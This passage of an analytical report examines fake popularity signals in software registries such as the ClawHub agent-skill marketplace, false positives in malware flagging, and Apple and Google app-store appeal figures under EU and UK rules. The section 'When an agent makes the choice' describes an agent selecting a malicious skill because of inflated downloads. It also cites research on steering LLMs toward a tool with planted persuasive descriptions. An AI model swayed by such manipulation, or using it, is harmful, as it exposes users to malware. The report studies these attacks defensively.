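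Both demonstrations relied on an unprotected counter. Silverfort reported the problem on 16 March, and OpenClaw fixed it in less than 24 hours.

O'Reilly and Silverfort each added far more fake downloads than the PyPI experiment did. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the median ClawHub skill had 515 downloads in June. O'Reilly added almost eight times that many, and Silverfort nearly 40 times.

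Silverfort's demonstration cannot show how many of the runs were due to the fake downloads, because the company did not publish a similar skill without inflating its count for comparison. People might have installed an Outlook skill anyway, particularly in March, when interest in ClawHub was at its height. Silverfort also counted runs instead of users, and one agent can run a skill many times. The company promotes its own plugin for checking skills in the same article, so it benefits if readers find the result alarming.

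Even so, the demonstrations show that fake downloads could put an unknown skill at the top of a ranking, and that real people then used it. This is compatible with what Shen and colleagues found, because a popularity count may have little effect on developers who compare packages carefully, while a high ranking still puts the software in front of many people who don't compare at all.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that attackers in the early 2026 malware campaign on ClawHub inflated downloads and ratings so that their skills would appear above legitimate ones. Analysts traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old.

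### When an agent makes the choice

Silverfort also asked its own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent chose the malicious skill and explained that it had the highest score. ClawHub calculated this score partly from downloads, so the agent was indirectly relying on the fake count. Silverfort describes only one such choice, and the skill's description also suited the request, so the test shows that an agent can make this mistake but not how often it happens.

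In a more systematic test of older models, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*) gave each model two identical tools and added a sentence to the description of one. When the sentence said that more than 100,000 users trusted the tool, GPT-4.1, which could use both, used that tool correctly in 58% of cases and the other in 45%. The claim made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model.

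Both models responded far more strongly to a sentence that said the tool was the most effective one and should be used whenever possible, using it more than seven times as often as the other. An attacker who can influence an agent this easily may not need to fake any downloads. Newer models may behave differently, but registries can reduce the risk by keeping popularity out of the scores they give to agents.

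### What popularity is worth as evidence

Suppose a developer appeals a flag by pointing out that the software is popular. The invented scanner from the base-rate example flagged 950 malicious items and 1,980 harmless ones, so a flagged item had a 32% chance of being malicious. Popularity should lower that figure only to the extent that it is more common among harmless flagged items than among malicious ones.

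Let *q* be the chance that an item is malicious before the reviewer considers its popularity, and let *k* be the number of times more common popularity is among the harmless items. For a popular item, the chance becomes:

*q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

The table assumes that 20% of the harmless flagged items are popular and varies the share of malicious ones.

| How common popularity is | Popular harmless items | Popular malicious items | Chance that a popular flagged item is malicious |
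|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times commoner among harmless items | 396 | 19 | 5% |
| 2.4 times commoner among harmless items | 396 | 79 | 17% |
| Equally common in both groups | 396 | 190 | 32% |

Popularity is a strong defence in the first row, but in the last row attackers have bought as much of it as honest developers have earned, so a reviewer can't use it to tell the two apart.

The middle row uses real data from *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), in which Pandey, Singh and colleagues used AI models to examine 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp. On ClawHub, they found signs of a threat in 4.6% of the skills in the lowest download band, 2.9% in the middle band and 2.0% in the highest. The odds of finding these signs were about 2.4 times as high in the lowest band as in the highest. On skillsmp, where they measured popularity by stars, the rates were 5.8%, 7.4% and 6.6%,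 so popular skills were no safer.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that popularity is not a safety signal. The ClawHub figures suggest that it may carry a little information there, but much less than the factor of ten in the first row. The comparison is rough because the researchers left out the most and least popular skills, and about a third of the threats were hacking tools openly offered as such. The evidence on browser extensions is less favorable to popular developers, since the malware in Hsu and colleagues' data tended to have more users than extensions with no known problem.

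The value of *k* can also change. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub skills with more downloads were less likely to stay in the registry in their March data but more likely to in their June data. Staying listed isn't the same as being safe, but the reversal is a reason for platforms not to measure such a relationship once and build it into their rules. The researchers also warn that a measure stops being useful when people have a reason to manipulate it. If a platform announced that it would give popular items the benefit of the doubt, attackers would have a new reason to buy stars.

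Counting popularity in a developer's favor also makes everyone else look slightly worse. In the first row of the table, the chance that an unpopular flagged item is malicious rises from 32% to 37%. On ClawHub this could affect most developers, since 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment in June.

### Why more users do not raise the threshold for removal

The developer of a popular item might argue that a platform should need stronger evidence before removing it, because a mistake would affect so many people. But a decision to leave malware up would affect just as many. Suppose that missed malware costs each user ten times as much as a wrongful removal does. For an item with *N* users, the platform should remove it if:

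10*qN* > (1 − *q*)*N*

*N* appears on both sides and cancels out. The platform should remove the item if *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%, whether the item has 800 users or 6 million.

In the table, a popular item with a 5% chance of being malicious would stay up, while one with a 17% or 32% chance would come down. Popularity would have to be almost five times as common among harmless items as among malicious ones to bring the original 32% below the threshold, and the ratio in the ClawHub data is far lower.

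This calculation leaves out the developer's own loss. Including it helps developers with few users most. If a wrongful removal harms the developer as much as it harms 100 users combined, the threshold rises to about 17% for an item with 100 users but stays at about 9% for an item with a million.

A larger audience makes a careful review more valuable. Suppose a wrongful removal does one unit of harm to each user. If the platform removes an item that has a 32% chance of being malicious, the expected harm from a mistake is about 0.68 units per user, or about 540 units for an item with 800 users and 4 million for one with 6 million. A review that settled the question would avoid this harm, so the platform should review popular items sooner and spend more on reviewing them. The same is true if popularity has lowered the risk to 5% and the item stays up, because the expected harm from malware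 is still about 0.46 units per user.

### Signals that cost more to forge

Combining several weak signals into one score doesn't necessarily help. Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues (2025), in *SourceBroken*, studied SourceRank, a score for open-source packages that adds up 18 measures, including stars, contributors and the number of releases. An attacker can manipulate most of them. The score doesn't check whether a package really belongs to the repository it links to, so a malicious package can link to a famous project and inherit its stars. One false link can improve five of the 18 measures. On newly uploaded PyPI packages, the best result the researchers could get from SourceRank was an F1 score of about 15%. (F1 combines precision with the share of malware caught, and a perfect detector would score 100%.)

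The number of packages that depend on a package can also be faked, though this seems harder because someone has to write them. Swierzy and colleagues found 71,710 spam packages on npm, about 2% of the registry, apparently created to exploit tea, a scheme that promised to reward developers according to how much other software relied on theirs. Of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were spam. None of the top 1,000 was spam when the researchers also counted indirect dependents, meaning packages that rely on a package through another one. Spam packages mostly depend on each other, so they have fewer indirect dependents than a widely used library, which large parts of the registry rely on.

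For the same reason, Swierzy et al. recommend starting from projects known to be trustworthy and checking which packages they rely on. An attacker would then have to persuade the maintainers of a trusted project to use the malicious package, which is much harder than creating accounts. He et al. similarly suggest giving more weight to stars from active users and from developers who have adopted the software.

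Swierzy and colleagues consider a long record of popularity the hardest thing to fake. A merchant can deliver 1,000 stars this week but can't easily backdate five years of steady growth. However, an attacker can acquire a genuine record by waiting, as with the ShadyPanda extensions. Linking accounts to real-world identities would also make abuse harder, because a banned attacker could not simply open a new account, but some honest developers prefer to remain anonymous.

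Shen and colleagues favour evidence about how developers build their software. The OpenSSF Scorecard, for example, automatically checks practices such as code review and the handling of reported vulnerabilities. PyPI and npm also support build provenance, a cryptographic record of where and how a package was built. Provenance could help a developer show that a malicious release did not come from their usual build system. It does not show that the code is safe, since an attacker can obtain a valid record for malware.

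A reviewer who combines such signals should check that they are independent. Two signals that are each three times more common among harmless items combine to a factor of nine only if an attacker who fakes one is no more likely to fake the other. Stars and forks (copies that users make of a repository) don't meet this condition. About 7% of the accounts that He and colleagues linked to campaigns mostly starred and forked repositories, probably because some merchants sell both.

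## Apple's App Store: four sets of appeal figures

Apple publishes more about appeals than any of the marketplaces described so far, but its figures seem inconsistent. In 2025 it received 26,305 appeals against app removals and restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. It reversed its decision in 18% of the complaints it ruled on under a European law in the first half of that year. Much of the difference comes from what Apple counts in each figure.

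### The routes open to a developer

Apple checks each app or update with software and then with a person before it enters the store. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists what a developer can do after a rejection. The developer can reply through App Store Connect, the website for managing apps, attach screenshots or documents, and submit a corrected version. A developer who thinks the reviewer misunderstood the app or treated it unfairly can instead appeal to the App Review Board, a group inside Apple. Developers can also appeal to the board when Apple removes an app that was already in the store.

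If Apple closes the whole account, the developer has to petition the Board to reinstate it and give specific reasons, which is hard without knowing the accusation. In *Account terminated under 3.2(f)*, a solo developer with two small apps describes a July 2026 termination notice that cited "documented indications of fraudulent conduct" but named no action, date, app or transaction. (Section 3.2(f) is the clause of the developer agreement that Apple cites for fraud.) More than a week after replying, the developer had heard nothing.

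Some developers receive a notice of pending termination first, so they can respond while they still have an account, but the wait can still harm them. One company wrote in *15-year account flagged for termination over one unreleased app* that Apple had paused reviews of all its updates for a month. Another wrote in *Pending Termination Notice under Section 3.2(f)* that it had sent the Board a list of corrections and was still waiting two weeks later. Both accounts are forum posts by the accused developers and don't include Apple's side.

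Developers in the European Union have two further channels for complaints. The platform-to-business (P2B) regulation lets companies that sell through a platform complain to it, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) extends this right to ordinary users. Apple decides both kinds of complaint itself. The DSA also allows people to take a dispute to an outside body, but Apple reported one such dispute in the first half of 2025. It reported none in the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land, a trade publication about online advertising.

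### What it means that a person decides

Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company monitors apps already in the store. Its tools search for malware, for apps that change their function after approval, and for worrying complaints in user reviews. Anything they flag goes to App Review specialists, who decide whether the app breaks the rules and what to do about it. Apple says it never takes such action based on the tools alone.

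If so, a person could have stopped every removal. But the statement would still be true if the specialists only glanced at each flag and accepted 99 out of 100. Microsoft's staff also reviewed Material Theme before removing it and repeated the scanner's mistake.

The obvious missing number is how often Apple's specialists reject a flag. In 2025, Apple argued that error rates for the tools it uses to moderate user reviews "do not apply" because people make the decisions. By August 2026, it was using this argument in every field for accuracy figures in the European reporting template, PPC Land reports. The argument is poor because human review makes precision easier to measure, since somebody has already judged each flagged app. Reviewers who see mostly correct flags may also stop checking new ones closely.

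In Apple's *Independent Audit on the App Store* (2025), the outside auditor, Ernst & Young, reached a positive conclusion on 87 of 90 legal requirements but gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of Apple's algorithmic systems.

Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, disputes that people are really in charge. mobilegamer.biz's *App Store fraud crackdown wrongly nukes accounts and withholds millions from devs* reports his claim that Apple automatically removes all of a developer's apps and closes the account once it flags one app for fraud. Shoemaker bases this on conversations with several developers, who could not see what happened inside Apple and so could not tell a brief human check from no check at all.

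A technical fault can give even an attentive reviewer the wrong impression of an app. *From an Uber driver to a solo app founder* presents a developer's server logs from a review session in which the live connection failed seven times and attempts to reject fake offers produced errors. The reviewer left after about seven minutes without completing anything. Apple later closed the developer's account for fraud and refused the appeal. The logs don't prove that the broken session led to the termination, but a developer could easily have explained such a fault if Apple had asked.

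### The figures

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives worldwide figures. Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions that year and rejected 2,093,244 (23%). It approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection.

That last number can't be turned into a success rate, because Apple may reject the same app several times before approving it. It isn't a count of mistaken rejections either, since most of the developers who got an app approved on a later attempt had presumably fixed something. Only 151,159 rejections cited the safety section of Apple's guidelines, while 1,354,418 cited the performance section, which covers problems such as unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions.

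The figures on removals, terminations and European complaints are closer to reversal rates:

| Route | Period | Appeals or complaints | Decisions changed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against app removals, worldwide | 2025 | 26,305 | 423 | 1.6% |
| Appeals against account terminations, worldwide | 2025 | 10,127 | 499 | 4.9% |
| P2B complaints, EU | July 2024 to July 2025 | 48 | 5 | 10.4% |
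| DSA complaints, EU | January to June 2025 | 1,003 decided | 179 | 17.8% |

The two worldwide rates are shares of all appeals, including any still pending, because Apple doesn't say how many were pending. It does for the DSA complaints, of which 334 were pending. The final reversal rate for those complaints could have ranged from 13%, if Apple reversed none of the 334, to 38%, if it reversed them all.

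Developers appealed about 16% of removals and 5% of terminations. The termination rate in the table is higher than the previous year's. Someone replying to justanappguy's forum post *PLEASE HELP. Developer Account Terminated* (2025) gave Apple's 2024 figures as roughly 8,000 appeals and 225 restored accounts, a restoration rate of about 2.8%.

The DSA reversal rate, by contrast, fell at first. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024), which covers late March to June of that year, reports 134 reversals among 426 decided complaints (31%). Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) reports 228 reversals among 1,073 decided complaints (21%) for the second half of 2024. By early 2025 the rate was 18%. Over the same three periods, the median time to a decision rose from 8 days to 13 and then 15.

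A higher figure, 32%, appeared in August 2026. PPC Land calculates from Apple's report for the first half of that year that the company fully or partly changed 268 of 828 decisions about removal or reduced visibility. For suspended or terminated accounts, it changed 8 of 370, or 2.2%.

The earlier figure of 18% covers every kind of complaint, while the later figure of 32% covers only one, so the difference between them doesn't show a rise. The combined rate for the two categories is 23%, and Apple received another 454 complaints in the period. If none of those led to a reversal, the overall rate would be 17%, about the same as a year earlier.

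### Why one store yields such different rates

Apple's DSA figures combine App Review Board and P2B cases with complaints about deleted user reviews, advertising restrictions and Apple's handling of reports of illegal content. The reversal rate therefore covers complaints from users whose reviews were deleted as well as developers whose apps were removed. In the first half of 2025, Apple took about 17.7 million moderation measures in the EU, of which only 48,205 were app removals. Nearly all the rest involved ratings, reviews and accounts, and the account total includes customers and advertisers as well as developers.

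Worldwide, people who appealed against a termination did better than people who appealed against a removal, but in the 2026 European figures they did far worse. This is probably because the two sets of figures describe different people. In the European figures, a "removal" may be a deleted review, and a "termination" may be a customer's account.

The worldwide count of restored apps also suggests that many successful DSA complaints were not about apps. Germany was the only EU country among the ten with the most restorations, and it had only ten in all of 2025. Apple reversed 179 decisions under the DSA in six months. The comparison is rough because Apple doesn't say whether it assigns an appeal to the developer's country or to the national store that listed the app.

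The two processes also attract different people. To file a P2B complaint, a developer has to know about a fairly obscure regulation, and only 48 developers filed one in a year. They may well have been established companies with legal advice. An ordinary appeal only requires filling in a form, so a fraudster with many closed accounts has good reason to appeal each closure.

A reversal doesn't always show that Apple made a mistake. Apple briefly explains each successful P2B complaint, but not the others. Of the five in 2024–25, one developer got an app back after submitting information to address a violation. Two others submitted such information and kept accounts that Apple had flagged for termination but not yet closed. In the remaining two cases, Apple's own investigation found evidence for keeping the account. So at most two of the 48 complaints, about 4%, clearly exposed a mistake.

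The earlier years look similar. From July 2020 to July 2025, Apple received 211 P2B complaints and reversed 22 decisions (10%). Apple's explanations suggest that new evidence or a clarification cleared the developer in about seven of the 22. In the rest, the developer had fixed a problem, promised improvements or settled a dispute with another company.

Comparison with other companies doesn't help much. Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that very large platforms reversed their original decisions in 39% of the complaints they decided in the second half of 2025, but social media posts dominate that total. Reversal rates for individual services ranged from under 10% for YouTube to over 93% for the retailer SHEIN.

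### Testing Apple's explanation

Apple explains its low restoration rate in a footnote. It says that most appealed removals were for "illegality or fraud", and that it "consequently" rejects most of the appeals.

The first half of this is believable. Apple breaks down removals by ground, but not appeals. In 2025 it removed 166,899 apps, citing fraud for 90,608 (54%) and removing another 72,271 (43%) in a clean-up of outdated apps. Developers who have abandoned an app probably rarely appeal its removal, and those who still care about it can update it. Excluding the clean-up, fraud accounts for 96% of removals.

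The figures are also consistent with this explanation. If 95% of the 26,305 appeals concerned fraud and Apple rejected all of those, the 423 restorations would have come from the other 1,315 appeals, a success rate of 32%. A procedure that treats ordinary disputes generously could therefore have an overall success rate of 1.6% if enough fraudsters used it.

The termination figures fit Apple's explanation less well. Apple closed 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, 192,702 of them (99.8%) for fraud. Appeals against terminations succeeded three times as often as appeals against app removals, where the grounds are more mixed. If accusations of fraud kept the success rate down, appeals against terminations should have succeeded less often. This suggests that Apple's explanation is incomplete, though it doesn't refute it, because the two counts may work differently. For instance, one developer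 may file separate appeals for 20 apps.

Restoration rates were low in all ten of the places with the most appeals. Canada had the highest, at 3.3%, while the United States had 2.2% and mainland China 1.3%. A few countries with many fraudulent accounts therefore don't explain the low overall rate either.

The larger problem is the word "consequently". Apple gave fraud as the reason for the removal, and the developer is disputing that reason. The fact that most appellants are accused of fraud is evidence of guilt only if Apple's accusations are reliable, which the appeal is supposed to check.

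Apple restored some accounts that it had closed for fraud. Only 333 of the terminations in 2025 were for another reason, breaches of export controls. Even if Apple had restored all 333 of those accounts, at least 166 of the 499 restored accounts must have been closed for fraud, assuming that few of the appeals came from earlier years. The true number is probably much nearer 499. Some of those developers may have won by promising to reform, but others were presumably innocent. MacRumors' *Apple Apologizes to Developer After Indigenous Language App Wrongly Removed* (2021) describes an earlier case in which Apple admitted a mistake. According to one reader's comment, the developer had spent six or seven months trying to get the app back.

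Most of the accounts that Apple closes may never have had an app in the store, since it closed more than twice as many accounts for fraud as it removed apps. A developer quoted in *Developer Accounts Removed* (Tsai, 2026) claims to have used an account only for reading documentation and downloading resources for two years before Apple terminated it. A developer like this loses little and may not bother to appeal, so the appeal figures would rarely include this kind of mistake.

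Shoemaker alleges that some innocent developers are victims of sabotage, in which marketing agencies run fraudulent advertising campaigns for a competitor's app so that Apple's systems will flag it. Viktor Seraleev, whose account Apple closed in 2023, similarly blamed bought reviews and believed somebody had targeted him. Fake reviews are common. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) reports that Apple blocked nearly 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews in 2025. But as with GitHub stars, a fake review isn't evidence of who paid for it. Apple would need payment records or similar evidence to tell a guilty developer from a sabotaged one, and without it a finding of fraud is hard for either side to argue about.

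### Telegram's short removal

On 3 August 2026, the messaging app Telegram disappeared from the App Store in several countries. Sharma (2026), in *Telegram's Apple App Store mystery continues, but it's still available on Android*, reports that people who already had the app could keep using it, but nobody could download it to an iPhone. Telegram announced the same day that Apple had restored the app, but many users still couldn't find it.

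An Apple spokesperson later confirmed that the company had removed Telegram after a review found content that broke its rules on child sexual abuse material (Sellers, 2026, *Apple briefly removed Telegram from the App Store for CSAM violations*). Pavel Durov, Telegram's chief executive, said Apple had acted before contacting Telegram, and he blamed "takedown extortionists" (Kanchwala, *'Apple Removed Telegram From The App Store Before Contacting Us'*). PPC Land describes the material as planted in the app and then reported anonymously.

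The finding still counts as a true positive, because nobody seems to deny that the material was there. The dispute is about whether Apple should have removed the whole app before asking Telegram to delete the material. Apple's rules require apps that carry users' posts to filter them, accept reports and block abusive accounts. One planted item is weak evidence that Telegram did none of this. But few kinds of content justify faster action, and the removal ended quickly. It stopped new downloads but left installed copies alone.

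If Durov is right, Telegram received no more warning than the solo developers on Apple's forum, but it did get a quick answer. According to an article quoted in Tsai's *Digital Will Sues Apple Over Developer Account Termination*, the publisher Digital Will waited about five months for Apple to reinstate its account, which Apple did without explanation two months after receiving a lawyer's letter. In *Apple Removed FSNotes from European App Stores After 9 Years*, glushchenko complained in November 2026 that Apple had ignored requests for help with the removal of a note-taking app. The reason for that removal is unclear and may have had nothing to do with safety. Apple told the UK's competition regulator in February 2026 that it would make app review fairer, but these European and American appeal routes still depend on Apple's willingness to reply.

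Apple has reason to distrust what developers tell it. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation that found a network of more than 400 connected apps and domains, many presented as language tutors or fitness coaches. After each download, the app contacted a server that controlled whether it became a tool for making sexual images of real people from uploaded photos. Arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms appeared to be one trigger, so a reviewer who opened the app directly might have seen only the tutoring or coaching.

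The operators could have appealed with truthful screenshots of a harmless app and pointed out that Google had approved it, since the apps were in both stores. The company with the 15-year-old account made the same argument about its unreleased app, which had been on Google Play for half a year. Its argument may have been sincere, but Apple could not have used it to distinguish the company from the network.

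## Google Play's appeals and the promises made to the UK regulator

The disguised apps WIRED found also reached Google's Play store, although Google says it runs 10,000 safety checks on every app before publishing it. Google describes its appeals process in more detail than Apple does. Much of that detail comes from promises that both companies made in 2026 to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which accepted them in place of binding rules.

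### How Google reviews apps

*Play’s existing practices and policies relating to app review* (Google, 2026) describes two stages of review. Automated systems, some of which use machine learning, screen every new app and update. A specialist examines a submission only if these systems find a possible violation that requires human review, and can escalate difficult cases. Apple, by contrast, has a person check every submission. Google doesn't say which violations require human review, so software alone may reject some apps.

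In 2025 Google added generative AI models to this process to help its analysts find complex malicious patterns, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. A model's explanation of a piece of code could keep an analyst from misreading it, but it could also lead the analyst to expect malice, as an outside accusation may have done at Microsoft in the Material Theme case. It would help to know how often Google's analysts overrule the software, as it would with Apple's specialists.

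Google blocked 1.75 million apps and banned 80,000 accounts in 2025. These figures count Google's decisions, so they include any mistakes. If 1% of the blocked apps were harmless and within the rules, Google would have wrongly blocked 17,500.

Changes in these totals are hard to interpret too. Google stopped about 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to users' data in 2025, down from 1.3 million the year before. The fall could mean that developers behaved better, that Google's tools raised fewer false alarms, or that they missed more violations. heise online's *Google* reports that the number of blocked apps is also falling and that Google believes its defences deter attackers. Some evidence suggests attackers may be going elsewhere. Play Protect, Google's scanner for Android phones, found more than 27 million malicious apps from outside the store in 2025, up from 13 million in 2024.

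Google also tries to prevent disputes. Before submitting an app, developers can run an automated check that takes about 15 minutes and looks for common problems, such as a broken link to the privacy policy. Attackers probably learn less from this check than from ClawHub's downloadable scanner, because it looks for routine faults. In May 2026, Google announced a log that would show developers the status of every submission they had made (Google, 2026). If a scanner flags old code, the log could help a developer show that Google had approved it before.

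### From notice to decision

Google (2026) set out its appeal procedure in its commitments to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Whatever the penalty, Google notifies the developer by email and in the Play Console, the website for managing apps, and includes a direct link to the appeal form. But its promise to explain its decisions to UK developers mentions only rejected apps and updates, not suspensions or closed accounts. Google sends developers of Chrome extensions no notice when it removes an extension as malware.

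A developer who appeals receives a case number and an expected response time. Google then gives the case to a reviewer who knows the subject and had no part in the original decision. This reviewer first decides whether the app broke the rules. If it didn't, Google reverses the decision and the developer doesn't need to do anything else.

If the violation was real, the reviewer considers whether the penalty was appropriate, given the severity of the violation, the developer's record and what the developer wrote in the appeal. A developer who broke the rules by forgetting to disclose a feature can therefore still avoid a suspension.

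Because Google considers past violations, developers have a reason to contest even minor flags. If a hobbyist changes an app to save time instead of appealing a mistaken rejection, the rejection may stay on their record and count against them in a later dispute. Google does not promise to check whether earlier findings were correct.

A new reviewer who sees the same evidence may repeat the first reviewer's mistake. Google doesn't promise to show developers that evidence, so they may have to guess what to rebut.

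Google (2025) published an audit by Ernst & Young of Play's compliance with European law in the year to May 2025. The auditors confirmed that Google had met its own target of processing at least 80% of appeals within 10 business days. But Google counts an appeal as processed if it has asked the developer for more information, and the target sets no time limit for the remaining 20%.

The auditors also found that in June 2024 Google took too long to tell app developers the results of their appeals. Google put more resources into clearing the backlog and improved its training. In a sample of later cases, Google told developers the result within five business days of the decision.

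According to the audit, qualified people reviewed substantially all appeals, and the automated appeal decisions it describes concerned advertisements. The auditors checked the reviewers' qualifications by looking at their job descriptions and teams, which doesn't show how closely the reviewers examined each app.

The auditors' account of these tests doesn't include the share of appeals that succeeded. European law separately requires Google to report on complaints about Play, but an overall reversal rate would mix apps with user reviews, books and advertisements. Apple's European figures also mix apps with other things.

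Developers now have 180 days to appeal against an account termination. Google (2025) said the limit would allow it to prioritise appeals and decide them faster. That seems plausible, since the limit keeps very old cases out of the queue. Most developers who depend on an account will notice its closure quickly, but the limit is harder on those who get new evidence late, for instance if an antivirus company withdraws a mistaken detection a year after Google acted on it.

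### Mediation that Google can refuse

A UK developer who loses an appeal can apply for mediation through the Centre for Effective Dispute Resolution (CEDR), an independent body. The scheme exists because of the EU's platform-to-business rules, which the UK kept after Brexit. The developer submits a form summarising the complaint and stating when they could attend a session in the next 15 to 45 business days.

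CEDR passes the complaint to Google, which can reverse its decision, agree to mediate or refuse. Google may refuse if the complaint falls outside the scheme or if its evidence shows that the developer is "clearly not in compliance".

The second ground is a problem for developers contesting a false positive, because they dispute Google's evidence and Google alone decides whether that evidence is clear enough to make mediation unnecessary. Some filter is reasonable, since attackers could otherwise waste Google's time with hopeless cases, but CEDR could apply it instead of Google.

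If mediation goes ahead, its outcome doesn't bind either side, and the developer can still go to court. A mediator helps the two sides agree but doesn't rule on who is right. Mediation could work well if the developer accepts the violation and needs more time to fix it. It is less useful when the dispute is about whether an app steals passwords, because somebody has to examine the code to settle that.

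Applying may still be worthwhile, because Google has to look at the case again before it responds and may sometimes reverse its decision at that point. Google has promised to mention the scheme in rejection notices. It will tell only the CMA, in confidence, how often mediation takes place, so developers won't be able to judge their chances.

### Why the CMA accepted voluntary promises

In October 2025, the CMA designated Apple and Google as having strategic market status in mobile platforms. The designation lasts five years and allows the CMA to impose legally binding conduct requirements. For app review, the CMA accepted voluntary commitments instead. It published drafts in February 2026, and the final versions took effect on 1 April.

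In its response to critics, the CMA said developers had mainly complained of a lack of transparency and trust in existing procedures. It thought the companies could write these procedures down, improve some of them and report on the results sooner if the CMA did not have to draft binding rules first. This would also free its staff for other work. Google said in *An update on the CMA’s assessment of our mobile ecosystem* (2026) that it believed its practices were already fair.

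Most of the 53 people and organisations that responded to the drafts opposed the plan. Thirty-four of the 53 were individuals or small developers, so the opposition can't have come only from large companies and trade bodies. Many respondents distrusted Apple and Google because of their past conduct and thought the drafts left the two companies too much discretion. Several others called the plan pragmatic.

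The Coalition for App Fairness, which represents more than 80 companies, made the most detailed case against the commitments. Its members would gain financially from tougher regulation, since its main demands are for rival app stores and the freedom to send customers to payment systems outside an app. But the coalition is correct on its central legal point, that the commitments fall outside the formal mechanisms in the Act that created the digital markets regime. *The UK digital markets regime in action*, by the law firm Kennedys, makes the same point.

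Under the Act, a company that breaks an enforceable commitment made during a formal investigation can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, but no such fine applies to these promises. A developer harmed by a broken promise also can't sue for damages, as they could if Apple or Google had breached a conduct requirement.

The CMA conceded that the lack of direct enforcement was the main drawback. It argued that both companies still had good reason to comply, because it would monitor them and could impose requirements if they didn't. The coalition had already objected that imposing requirements would take too long. It estimated two months for drafting, at least one for consultation, two for revisions and perhaps six for implementation, a total of about 11 months before a requirement took effect. The CMA would then have to investigate any breach.

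The CMA expects a shorter process if it bases the requirements on the commitments. This seems realistic when a company has broken a clear promise, since the CMA could reuse the wording and allow little time for implementation. It seems less realistic when a promise fails because it is too vague, since the CMA would then have to write clearer wording and most of the coalition's timetable would apply.

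National Technology News' *Apple and Google agree app store commitments with CMA* quotes Tom Smith, a competition lawyer and former CMA director, who called the original package "so lightweight that it barely exists". *The United Kingdom Competition and Markets Authority Demurs from Imposing Conduct Requirements*, an article by the law firm Steptoe, points to doubts about whether the CMA could still make decisions with effects outside the UK, particularly in the United States.

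The CMA's later actions suggest that it was willing to use its powers. According to its page on its mobile work, it proposed binding rules in June 2026 that would let developers direct customers to outside payment systems, and in October it proposed another on access to the iPhone's contactless chip. These proposals also fit its claim that it wanted to spend its time on other matters. It gave appeals, which matter to developers whose apps are wrongly flagged, a lower priority than payments.

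### How the CMA will check compliance

The CMA said it would not normally accept commitments if compliance was hard to observe. The coalition argued that this was such a case, because only Apple and Google can see how their reviewers make decisions. The CMA replied that it would receive confidential reports and could demand further information. If it suspected a breach, it could also appoint an outside expert to investigate.

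Some respondents also wanted an independent audit, but the CMA said its own oversight would provide the scrutiny. The European audit of Play supports the case for one. Ernst & Young found the June 2024 delays without a regulator having to suspect a problem first, and tested a sample of cases to see whether Google had fixed them.

The CMA also plans to use developers' complaints as a "useful barometer" of whether the commitments are working. Many complaints about the same fault would be informative, but a small number would be as hard to interpret as a small number of appeals, particularly if developers are afraid to annoy a company that controls their access to customers.

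### Where Apple's promises differ from Google's

Google has cited evidence that developers prefer its reviewers to Apple's. A 2022 CMA study reported that many developers found Google's process less onerous and its reasons clearer. At a CMA workshop in March 2025, some developers said Google was more flexible. Google selected this evidence to support its case, and none of it measures how often Google's decisions are right. The table shows what Apple has since promised in its *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026) and what Google has promised in its own commitments.

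| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Explains how a rejected submission breaks the guidelines | Explains why it rejected an app or update |
| Independence from the company's own apps | Separate review team | Separate review team |
| Who decides an appeal | App Review Board | A specialist with no part in the first decision |
| Retaliation | None for complaints, public comments or use of legal rights, with exceptions | No adverse treatment "solely" because of a complaint, an appeal or contact with the CMA |
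| Time for a first review | Aims to decide 90% within 24 hours | No target |
| Time for an appeal | No deadline | No deadline |
| Public figures on appeal times | Share completed within 60 days | Median time to act on a complaint |

Both companies promise to keep reviewers separate from the teams that make their own apps. This should help a developer whose app competes with one of theirs, but it doesn't address honest mistakes by reviewers. Google addresses those mistakes by promising a new reviewer, while Apple makes no equivalent promise about the members of its board.

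Apple lets developers use an appeal to challenge a guideline itself, but Google's appeal procedure doesn't include challenges to a policy. Developers need a way to question a rule because a reviewer who applies a bad rule correctly will uphold the original decision. Google does offer UK developers an annual meeting about app review, where they can raise such concerns.

The drafts contained no protection against retaliation. The coalition objected, noting that when Apple closed Epic Games' Swedish developer account in 2024, it cited Epic's public criticism as one reason. The CMA then persuaded both companies to add a promise not to retaliate. Apple's promise covers public comments, but Apple reserves the right to respond "appropriately" to a developer who has not acted in good faith. Google's promise doesn't mention public criticism, and it only rules out penalising a developer "solely" because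 of a complaint. Google could still penalise a developer partly for complaining if it had another reason.

Apple has said it will announce important changes to its guidelines on the day they take effect, so a developer could unknowingly break a rule that did not exist the day before. The coalition argued that the platform-to-business rules require at least 15 days' notice. Apple added a footnote acknowledging its obligations under those rules and promised developers adequate time to comply. The CMA expects Apple to provide that time through grace periods, as it did when it announced new age ratings in July 2025 and gave developers until the end of January 2026.

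### Deadlines for the difficult cases

The coalition wanted deadlines for the submissions that miss Apple's 24-hour target, because Apple could otherwise hold an app indefinitely and still meet the target. If Apple met the target exactly on its worldwide total of 9.1 million submissions in 2025, about 910,000, or 10%, would take longer than a day. The CMA replied that a deadline might rush the most complex decisions. Instead, it got Apple to publish the share of reviews completed within four days, and Google to publish its mean and median review times and the time within which it completes 99% of reviews.

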